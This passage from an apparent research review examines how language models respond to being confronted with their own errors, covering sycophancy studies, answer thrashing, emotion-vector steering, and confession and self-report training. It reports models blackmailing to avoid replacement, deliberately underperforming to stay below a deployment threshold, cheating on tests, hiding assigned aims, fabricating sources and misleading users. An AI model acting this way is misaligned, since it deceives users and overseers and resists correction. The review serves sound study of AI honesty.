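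*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure, separately from whether they know the right answer. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. The benchmark provides a controlled way to get models to say things they have reason to know are false, but it doesn't measure how they respond when someone shows them the false statement alongside a principle they have professed.

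An experimenter could ask a model whether it ever makes up sources, then request references on obscure topics until it cites one that doesn't exist. The experimenter could then continue four copies of the conversation from that point. In the first, the user would quote both the model's promise not to make up sources and the false reference. In the second, the user would mention only the false reference. In the third, the experimenter would first delete the promise from the conversation, much as Kumaran and colleagues overwrote a model's first answer. The fourth would attribute both statements to another assistant.

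Using copies of the same conversation is important here because it confronts every group with the same fabrication. In separate conversations, a promise might change which sources the model makes up. A model that has just promised to be accurate may avoid easy mistakes and invent only references that are hard to check, so its fabrications would differ from those of a group that had made no promise.

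People who didn't know which copy a reply came from could sort the replies into the six kinds. The experimenter would also ask for more references at the end and count the false ones. If quoting the promise led to more excuses than mentioning the reference alone, but only when the model had written both, that would be dissonance-like. If quoting the promise led to fewer false references, that would resemble the result of the hypocrisy experiments on people.

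The experiment would also need some versions in which the user wrongly accuses the model of inventing a real source, to show whether the model is admitting a fabrication or just giving in to the user.

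## Measurements of tone and of internal states during conflict

A model's tone shifts when a user disputes its answer, and it shifts further when the user is more forceful. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged 14 models' facts, explanations and advice and collected 32,340 replies. Each challenge had a mild, a medium and a strong version, and one ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false." Models apologised in 22.5 per cent of replies to mild challenges and 42.4 per cent of replies to strong ones. The strong versions gave no more evidence than the mild ones, so the extra apologies were a response to the user's manner.

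Apologies were a poor guide to whether a model had conceded anything. Models apologised in 33 per cent of replies and kept the original claim in 65 per cent, and 59 per cent of the apologies came in replies that kept the claim. Models therefore apologised in about 30 per cent of the replies that kept the claim and about 39 per cent of those that softened, dropped or replaced it. A language model classified the replies. It agreed with a human expert on 97 per cent of apologies but on only 71 per cent of judgements about the claim, so the apology rates are more reliable.

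Apologies also follow stock formulas. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), the chatbot apologised in much the same words whether it had miscalculated an average, misunderstood a message or been unable to look up citations. Apologies were the strongest positive predictor of students' continued use. This may be because they restored trust, or because students who used the chatbot more had more occasions to correct it. If users prefer a model that apologises, post-training on their judgements would reinforce the habit.

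*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies AI agents that could apologise to one another and pay compensation. Some apologies and payments preceded mutual cooperation, but others preceded continued mutual defection. The paper recommends judging an attempt at repair by what the agents do next.

Models sometimes criticise themselves for being inconsistent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's testing, quotes a copy of the model that wavered during a conversation and then wrote, "That inconsistency is on me." Such remarks were occasional and mild, and typically followed a failure or an apparent mistake. Nobody tested whether the model would have been equally critical of another assistant that wavered in the same way.

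There is also some evidence that defensive language has become less common. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an evaluation in which a psychiatrist wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke defences such as denial, rationalisation and projection, plus 75 control prompts. Another Claude model judged 15 per cent of Claude Opus 4's replies to be defensive, compared with 4 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 2 per cent for Mythos Preview. However, each test was a single message, so the models had no earlier statement of their own to defend.

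### Counterarguments and word counts

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove social pressure from the challenge. They first had a model write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, they asked the same model or a different one the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. They tested seven models on 2,052 questions from 57 subjects, with reasoning modes turned off.

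In one condition, the prompt named no author for the argument. In another, the prompt described the argument as the model's own reasoning from an earlier session. The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer. The first two columns of figures are averages over all four argument lengths, and the last two are for ten-sentence arguments only.

| Model | Own argument, no author named | Own argument, labelled as its own | Own long argument, no author named | Other models' long arguments, no author named |
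|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 13.6% |

How often models abandoned correct answers depended much more on which model was challenged than on who had written the argument. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 21 per cent in elementary mathematics and 81 per cent in moral disputes.

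Labelling the argument as the model's own made every model switch answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The label creates something like a real contradiction, because the model has just given one answer and is then told that it had argued for another. The label was misleading, though, since the model had written the argument on instruction. Nikeghbal and colleagues also compared the label only with no label. Crediting the argument to another capable model might have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that models give special weight to their own words.

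Without a label, whether the model had really written the argument made no consistent difference. GPT-5.1 gave way more often to its own arguments than to other models', but it also wrote unusually persuasive ones. It wrote 24 per cent of the arguments that Nikeghbal and colleagues chose as the most effective for each question, the largest share of the seven models. Khullar and colleagues found nearly the reverse when models rated their own code, since real authorship affected the ratings and a label alone hardly did. A model may need to recognise its own work to be lenient towards it, whereas it can only take on trust a claim about what it argued in another session.

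To measure tone, a program searched the text for four lists of words and phrases. Concession phrases, such as "upon reconsideration", were about six times as common in replies that switched answers as in replies that didn't. Resistance phrases, such as "I stand by", were more common in replies that kept the answer. Those replies were also longer, at about 1,800 characters compared with 1,150 for replies that switched.

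The program counted hedging in the model's first answer, before the challenge. Models that hedged more were more likely to switch later, which suggests that they were less sure to begin with. The program also counted confident words in the counterargument, and the more confident arguments were slightly less successful. However, the models had been told not to hedge in these arguments, so even the least confident ones were probably quite assertive.

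The counts of resistance and concession are therefore the only measures of how a model wrote after a challenge, and they partly restate its decision. A model that changes its answer from B to C will usually say that it has reconsidered, which tells us little beyond the change itself. The list of concessions also includes "I apologize", although Alnasser and colleagues found that models often apologise while keeping their claim.

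The counts are also crude because the program matched text inside longer words, so it would count the "but" in "attribute" and the "may" in "mayor" as hedges. Nikeghbal and colleagues describe the word lists as lightweight proxies. They don't break the counts down by model, and the three models that switched most often produced most of the switched replies, so some of the difference in wording and length may just reflect the styles of those models.

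A better test of tone would compare only replies in which the model kept its answer. Some prompts would present that answer as the model's own, and others as another assistant's. Any difference in hedging or justification between the two groups could then not be a by-product of the model switching its answer.

### Uncertainty and Trust Elasticity

Measurements inside a model might reveal effects of conflict that don't show in its tone. Qi and Lerman, who challenged models' views on health claims, also examined the probabilities that Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.3-70B gave to each of the seven possible ratings. They summarised these with normalised entropy, −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 7, where p is the probability of each rating. It is 0 if all the probability is on one rating and 1 if it is spread evenly over all seven.

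Suppose a model initially gives "disagree" a probability of 90 per cent and "strongly disagree" 10 per cent. After a challenge, it gives "neutral" 60 per cent and "somewhat disagree" 40 per cent. Its entropy before and after is:

- before: (0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322) / 2.807 ≈ 0.17
- after: (0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322) / 2.807 ≈ 0.35

The model's uncertainty has risen by 0.18, and its most likely rating has moved two points, from "disagree" to "neutral". If the challenge came from a professor (source rank 3) who cited a survey (evidence rank 2), the Trust Elasticity is 2 / (3 × 2), or about 0.33.

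Qi and Lerman then tested whether larger changes in uncertainty went with larger absolute Trust Elasticity. The correlation was 0.19 for Llama and a non-significant 0.12 for Qwen. They also calculated how far a model's stated confidence exceeded its internal certainty, defined as 1 minus the entropy. This gap correlated with Trust Elasticity at 0.18 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. Rank correlations, which also capture curved relationships, were somewhat higher, up to 0.33.

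The method almost guarantees some association, because the entropy and the rating are calculated from the same seven probabilities. When the rating changes, some of those probabilities must have changed, and this will often change the entropy as well. The measure therefore doesn't identify a separate state, such as tension, that might have caused the change of view.

Qi and Lerman report that entropy had a floor of about 0.35 in both models, even when a model was fully committed to one rating. Such a floor would by itself make a fully committed model that stated a confidence of 0.95 seem overconfident by 0.30. But they also report some starting values near zero for Llama, which is inconsistent with the floor.

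Even a strong correlation would be only indirect evidence of dissonance, because a model can reasonably become less certain when it reads that a large trial contradicts it.

### The Hypocrisy Gap

In 2023, Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and two colleagues used the term "cognitive dissonance" for cases where a language model's output disagreed with an estimate of truth read from its internal activity. They used the term for the mismatch itself, whereas Festinger's theory is about what people do in response to a mismatch.

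Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, measured a similar mismatch in sycophantic replies. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, ideally each with a recognisable meaning. They asked the model, in neutral terms, whether claims were correct. Half the claims were true and half false, and they trained a simple classifier to use the features to tell true claims from false ones. The classifier gave them a "truth direction", a weighted combination of features that tended to be higher for true claims.

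The researchers then had a user assert a wrong answer and asked the model to explain whether the user was right. They calculated two scores along the truth direction, one for the true claim under neutral questioning and one averaged over the model's explanation. To get the Hypocrisy Gap, they put both scores on a common scale and subtracted the second from the first. A large positive gap means that the model's activity matched the truth under neutral questioning but matched it less when the model wrote the explanation.

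The researchers measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply has a larger gap than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The small Gemma model scored 0.73, Llama-3.1-8B 0.59 and Qwen3-1.7B 0.55. When they counted only the cases where the classifier indicated that the model recognised the truth, the scores were 0.74, 0.56 and 0.55.

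A simpler method, based on the probabilities of the two verdicts, scored between 0.41 and 0.50. The Hypocrisy Gap did better, but the simpler method was easy to beat because it did no better than chance. The Hypocrisy Gap's uncertainty interval included 0.5, the chance level, for Qwen on both tests and for Llama on the second, so the evidence is clear on both tests only for Gemma.

The score for the explanation also covers the final line, where the model states whether the user is correct, so it may partly detect the verdict it is supposed to reveal. Leaving that line out of the average would be an easy way to check this. Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that averaging mixes the reasoning with the verdict, and they caution that "internal belief" is only shorthand for alignment with the truth direction.

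If the measure worked well, it could help distinguish a model that has changed its view from one that is only agreeing with the user. This would be useful after an induced-compliance essay, when a model's ratings might move without any change in its internal estimate. But a model could have a large gap between its ratings and its internal estimate and show no sign of trying to close it, which would be more like ordinary flattery than dissonance.

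### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that during training, the model's reasoning sometimes alternated between two answers in increasingly distressed language, a pattern Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one example, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 square centimetres but then wrote 48. It apologised, typed in capitals, wrote "I think a demon has possessed me" and gave 48 as its final answer.

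The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed it as 48, so the model had earned higher rewards for writing 48. Anthropic traced the model's "48" to a feature that promoted this number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which describes internal activity in words, produced "the standard answer is 48" from the same part of the text. The model had apparently memorised 48 while calculating 24.

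A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, and one associated with frustration was active in some episodes. But neither feature is specific to contradiction. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning without distressed language, and Anthropic estimates that it was genuinely active in about 0.5 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The frustration feature was also active when the model was stuck on a hard integral.

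The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview has better evidence on timing. Anthropic averaged the model's internal activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Patterns associated with being stubborn, obstinate and outraged rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Patterns for calm and contentment did the opposite. Thrashing occurred in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than with Opus 4.6. It also happened with variable names in code, so Anthropic now thinks that any memorised sequence can cause it, not only a memorised wrong answer.

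Thrashing involves a real inconsistency, distressed language and an internal change that begins at the right moment, but it differs from what Festinger described. A person who kept writing 48 could reduce the conflict by finding a fault in the calculation that gives 24. In the published example, the model kept calculating 24 and writing 48, and its remarks about possessed fingers explained the conflict without resolving it.

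The distressed language may also be imitation. People who keep making the same typing error complain about it in writing, and a model that has just made the same error five times may continue in that style. The emotional patterns would then be part of how the model produces exasperated text. An experimenter could test this by having the model read the same transcript presented as another assistant's work. If the patterns rose just as much, they would reflect the situation in the transcript rather than the model's own conflict.

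When Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 about thrashing, one copy called it a candidate for "genuinely bad experience", because something outside the model's reasoning was overriding its computation. This is a reasonable argument about what could matter for a model's welfare, but it is not a report of what happened during those episodes, since the interviewed copy had no memory of them.

### Changing emotion representations

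The measurements above don't show whether an internal state affects what a model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested this by altering the states. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then recorded its internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Finally, they removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text and called the result for each word an emotion vector.

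The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting one from it. On seven programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, an early version of the model did so in 22 per cent of runs without steering and 72 per cent when they added a smaller amount of the "desperate" vector.

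One of their experiments comes closer to a confrontation. The model received feedback on its earlier replies and could maintain its position or give in. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic, while subtracting one of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher. An internal state can therefore influence whether a model gives in and how it speaks to the user. But the experimenters induced the state, so the results don't show that being caught in a contradiction would produce it.

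Steering also showed that tone can reveal little about a model's internal state. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote outbursts in capitals as it cheated. But when they added "desperate", it could cheat just as readily in composed, methodical prose, so a count of emotional words would have missed this case.

In ordinary tasks, the activity of the "desperate" vector sometimes rather resembles the drive in Festinger's theory. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved, the vector's activity rose as attempts failed and fell when the model settled for proving only a trivial case. It spiked again when the model doubted that this would work. A person's discomfort might follow a similar pattern if they lowered their standards to escape it. However, the trigger was failure rather than inconsistency, and this was a single transcript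 in which nobody intervened to test whether the vector had caused the model to settle for the trivial case.

According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the vectors mainly reflect the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing at that moment, so they do not seem to record a lasting mood. If the model writes a story, they track the character's emotions, then may return to the assistant's when the story ends. The model may still be able to keep track of an emotional state, without holding it continuously, by looking back at earlier activity through its context window.

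### From an internal state to dissonance

An internal state counts as part of a dissonance-like process only if it arises from the model's own inconsistency and helps cause the defensiveness or the change in attitude or conduct that follows. The thrashing results partly meet the first condition, and the steering results show that a state of this general kind could meet the second. No experiment has yet tested both conditions in the same conversations.

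The false-reference experiment would be a good place to measure how active the "guilty", "afraid" and "calm" vectors are just before the model replies. The measurements would cover each copy of the conversation, including the one that attributes the statements to another assistant. A hostile message might activate the same vectors, so a further copy would contain an equally angry complaint without any contradiction.

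If one of the vectors responded most strongly to the model's own contradiction, the experimenter could return it to its usual level and see whether the model made fewer excuses. A control group would need an unrelated change of the same size, since any large disturbance might alter the reply. This would be a more direct test than Zanna and Cooper's placebo pill, which gave people another explanation for their unease but didn't remove it.

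Meeting both conditions would still not show that the model felt discomfort. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same vectors are active when the model represents the emotions of a user or a fictional character. A strong "guilty" signal after a confrontation could therefore mean that the model is representing a guilty assistant. The signal could shape the reply as the theory predicts even if the model feels nothing.

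## Training models to admit and correct their own errors

Developers can train a model to respond well when confronted with its own inconsistencies, whether or not anything inside it resembles dissonance. A model that corrects itself honestly first checks whether the criticism is right. If it is, the model says exactly what was false and what is still true, corrects whatever depended on the false claim, and doesn't invent a reason for the error. If the criticism is wrong, the model keeps its original answer.

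Suppose a model has promised never to make up sources and then cites two articles on sleep and memory, one invented and one real. The user can't find either, quotes the promise back and calls both fake. The model can search a library catalogue.

| Reply | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Honest self-correction | "I can't find the first article in the catalogue or in the journal's own index, and I shouldn't have cited it. I was also wrong to say that I never make up sources. The second article is real, and here is its catalogue entry. I've removed the paragraph that relied on the first." |
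| Defensive | "Both articles exist. The first is probably behind a paywall, but a 2019 review also cites it." |
| Capitulating | "You're absolutely right, and I'm deeply sorry. I made up both articles and have deleted them." |

The honest reply doesn't explain why the model invented the article, because the model has no record of why it did. The reply also doesn't need to express remorse.

### The self-correction blind spot

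A model has to notice an error before it can admit it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in the user's. In one version of an example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui puts "The answer is 3" in the model's turn and lets the model continue.

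The blind spot is the proportion by which a model's correction rate falls when the error is in its own turn rather than in the user's text. A model that reaches the right answer in 60 per cent of cases when the error is in the user's text, and in 15 per cent when the error is in its own turn, would have a blind spot of 1 − 15/60, or 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering, and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

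The models were therefore more critical of the user's text than of their own, as dissonance theory would predict. But nobody had objected to the error in either version, so the models had nothing to defend. A model is also expected to reply to a false answer in the user's message, but when the false answer is in its own turn, the answer looks finished and the model often ends its turn there. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

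Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5 per cent of the errors without "Wait" and 79.3 per cent with it. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89.4 per cent. These results make a motive to protect the answer even less likely, because a model with a strong tendency to defend its answer would presumably need more than one word to give it up.

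Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training data. Most of the replies used to train non-reasoning models contain no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while two large collections written by reasoning models have medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections, which reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, but the model also improved on mathematical problems.

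Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the problem mainly affects models that answer immediately. The errors were also planted. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent, so they could have caught at least that share of their own errors.

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that always changed its answer would score no worse for it. To detect this, we would also need to add "Wait" after right answers and count how many the model abandons. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which self-correction sometimes made right answers wrong. It recommends having the model review its work in a new session, where it reads the text as if someone else had written it.

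### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit false answers when asked. The training data included each of 385 school-level questions twice, once with a right answer and once with a false one. In both cases, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. Because the training covered both of the model's turns, GPT-4.1 also learned to give some false answers.

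The researchers tested whether this honesty would extend to more serious matters. They gave the model hidden aims in four long tasks and told it to keep them secret. In one, it had to arrange travel for a group of visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim, while the trained version nearly always admitted it. In runs without a hidden aim, the trained version falsely confessed at most 1 per cent of the time.

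They summarised this with the F1 score, which counts both missed and false admissions against a model:

F1 = 2 × true admissions / (2 × true admissions + false admissions + missed admissions)

Training on 770 short examples that never mentioned hidden aims raised the model's average score from 0 to 0.98, a large effect. A model that admitted 97 of 100 hidden aims and falsely confessed in one of 100 other runs would score about the same (194/198).

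However, the trained model reported its instructions whether or not it had followed them. A hidden instruction is still in the context window when someone asks about it, so the model only has to repeat it. An invented reference is harder to report because there was no instruction to invent it that the model could repeat.

The method's success also depended on what the model seemed to believe. Li and colleagues tested this with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. They trained one version to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true, and it mostly failed to admit hidden aims. Another version, trained to call its usual answer true, admitted them much more often. Rewarding a model for retracting answers it still believes may therefore teach it to retract on request rather than to be honest.

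After a model was trained to give false answers, it followed the system prompt in 61 per cent of cases where the user gave conflicting instructions, down from 72 per cent before. The system prompt had also told it to keep its aims secret, so some of its new honesty could just be disobedience. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but wasn't the main cause.

The researchers got the most detail by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking more open ones. Once the model had admitted to a hidden aim, it tended to elaborate, whereas starting with an open question led to more denials. This is the reverse of snowballing, because the earlier admission made further honesty more likely.

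### Confessions

In OpenAI's training method, the model replies, and a system message then prompts it to write a confession listing what the reply should have done, whether it did so and any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the reply. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets another for admitting it.

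In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11 words. In its confession, it acknowledged that the sentence didn't appear to have 12 words and that it hadn't followed the instruction.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model wouldn't learn to deceive the judge of its confessions too. Suppose a false confession fools the judge half the time. An honest one earns more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time, which is likely when the model can point to a specific error, such as a sentence with the wrong number of words. In an experiment with a deliberately weak judge, the model's main replies tricked the judge increasingly often, but its confessions became more accurate.

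The argument is less convincing when a fault is hard to demonstrate. If a model's confession reports no faults, the judge has to check the whole reply to verify this, which is as hard as judging the reply in the first place. The argument is stronger for invented references, because a judge with a search tool can check whether an article exists.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. From OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

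Confessions don't necessarily improve the conversation with the user. OpenAI reports that models sometimes confess to something they hide in the main reply. A model could therefore tell a user that an invented article is behind a paywall, then tell the developer that it made the article up. This would help the developer find the problem, but the model would still have misled the user.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further by putting the honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which are off while the model writes its main reply, so training the persona can't make that reply worse or more honest.

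### Differences between training runs

When developers reward only right answers, whether a model admits failure can depend largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took small models that already admitted some failures and trained them on arithmetic puzzles, which require combining four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded the models for solving the puzzles, not for admitting failure.

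Across 20 repeats of the same training with a small Qwen model, the share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34 and 49 per cent, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Ten runs ended above the starting admission rate and ten below, so training hadn't generally made the model less candid. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten continuations from the same halfway point differed only in the randomness of the model's later attempts, yet their final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

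Feng and colleagues found similar variation in a behaviour unrelated to admissions. They taught models the phrase "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it, and after further training its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. The rate of admitting failure may have varied so much because nothing in the reward specified when to do it.

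Inserting the blank line that normally came before an admission also made the models admit errors more often, but adding a message that the attempt had failed did not make their admissions more consistent. The blank line contained no information about the error, so a model's failure to admit an error doesn't show that it was hiding the error. It may not have recognised the error, or it may have recognised it without reporting it.

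The researchers reduced the variation by penalising a model for departing from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This made the 1.5-billion-parameter models somewhat worse at the puzzles, while larger ones solved slightly more. Two developers could therefore use the same training method and get models with similar test scores but very different responses to their own mistakes, unless they measured and trained those responses directly.

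### Training with true and false accusations

A developer who rewards a model for conceding true accusations may teach it to concede every accusation. Suppose 90 per cent of the accusations in training are true, and the model judges an accusation correctly 70 per cent of the time when it checks. Checking would earn the reward 70 per cent of the time, but conceding without checking would earn it 90 per cent, so training would favour conceding every time.

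If 90 per cent of the accusations were false, training would favour rejecting all of them, and the model could then behave like Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted helpful corrections as well as mistaken ones. With equal numbers of true and false accusations, training would instead favour checking whether each one was true, because checking would earn the reward 70 per cent of the time, while always conceding or always refusing would earn it half the time.

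Even with equal numbers of true and false accusations, a model can learn to rely on some other difference between them. If users are angry only when they are right, for example, it can learn to concede to anger. It would be better to use pairs of identically worded accusations, one about an invented article and one about a real one, and let the model look up both. Some accusations should also be partly true, like the one about the two sleep articles, so that the model has to separate what was false from what was correct.

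Li and colleagues balanced their training data in this way, with as many right answers as wrong ones, but their user asked a neutral question rather than accusing the model. The low rate of false confessions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the trained model would hold firm if a user insisted that it had lied. Their experiment with very hard questions also suggests that true accusations should come with evidence, because a model that is confidently wrong can otherwise concede only by saying something it doesn't believe.

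### Causes, records and the limits of asking

An accurate admission doesn't show that the model knows what caused the error, as Claude Fable 5's case illustrated. In one of OpenAI's tests of confession training, the model's instructions implied that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, Barak and colleagues found, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. A judge can't easily confirm a motive, so rewarding models for explaining their motives could teach them to give plausible explanations, whether or not they're true.

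A model can confess convincingly to something another model did. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks with hidden aims, then questioned the trained version as if it had done them. The trained version detected the hidden aims almost as well as when it had done the tasks itself, although it revealed fewer details. Much of what it reported must therefore have come from reading the transcript. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have better access to its own earlier activity than to another model's, but they hadn't yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate.

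Forcing a model to confess can also produce falsehoods. The researchers started Claude Sonnet 4's replies with words such as "My secret objective is", and the model then revealed every detail of its hidden aims if it had no cover story. When its instructions included an innocent cover story, Claude mentioned that story in at least 97 per cent of trials and often added invented details before returning to the truth.

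If a record can settle the question, checking it is better than asking the model. A catalogue can show whether an article exists, a log can show whether a program ran, and an earlier copy of a file can show whether an agent restored it. Asking is more useful when the records are too long to read in full, because an admission can help someone find the relevant part. But there may still be problems even if a confession mentions none. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer honestly and still omit a problem nobody thought to ask about.

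Giving the record to another model doesn't fully solve this. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models used a verified record to judge whether a source of reward information was honest. Three large models reliably caught a lying source but sometimes judged an honest one to be lying. How often they made this mistake depended on irrelevant details, such as which answer letter stood for "honest". A model checking its own references might likewise withdraw a real one, even when given the catalogue entry.

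### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, sets a stricter standard of honesty than many people follow. Claude should basically never lie, even to spare someone's feelings about a gift. It should express as much confidence as the evidence supports and not give vague answers to placate people. This standard rules out both the invented paywall and the insincere concession.

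Anthropic also asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, but without "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". It argues that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse because fear distorts their judgement. It hopes that Claude can recognise its flaws without concluding that its deeper commitments aren't real. In Festinger's terms, Claude should reduce the dissonance between its conduct and its principles by changing its conduct.

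OpenAI (2025) sets out similar norms in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The assistant shouldn't mislead users with false statements or by omitting important information, and it shouldn't change its position just to agree with them. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The assistant replies that this contradicts the scientific consensus but adds that it isn't there to persuade them.

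Under the Spec, an assistant that makes a significant error should try to acknowledge it immediately and then correct course or ask for guidance. The Spec illustrates this with a question about the capital of Australia. Answering "Canberra" is best, answering "Sydney" and then correcting it has "minor issues", and leaving "Sydney" uncorrected is a violation. The ranking is sensible, but a model trained only on replies that are right from the start may never learn to correct itself. Tsui gives much the same explanation for the self-correction blind spot.

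According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision of the Spec clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to confrontations, because a false accusation rests on a false premise and o3's story about its laptop was a false claim about what it could do.

Neither company claims that its models always meet these standards. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target, and Anthropic expects that some of Claude's conduct will not fit the constitution.

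Anthropic's standard could be hard to apply when a user quotes Claude's contradictions back to it. The company wants Claude to feel free to rebuff attempts to destabilise its sense of self. A user who says that Claude's honesty is a pretence may be attempting this, or may have just found a false reference in one of Claude's answers. Claude should check the reference in either case, but a model that has learned to treat such messages as manipulation might not check it.

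The guidance on self-reproach also makes Claude's tone harder to interpret. If training works as Anthropic intends, Claude will admit a fabrication calmly. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to mask any negative internal states it may have, but training on calm admissions could change Claude's wording without changing its internal state. Researchers could test this by measuring the "guilty" and "afraid" vectors during the same confrontation before and after such training.
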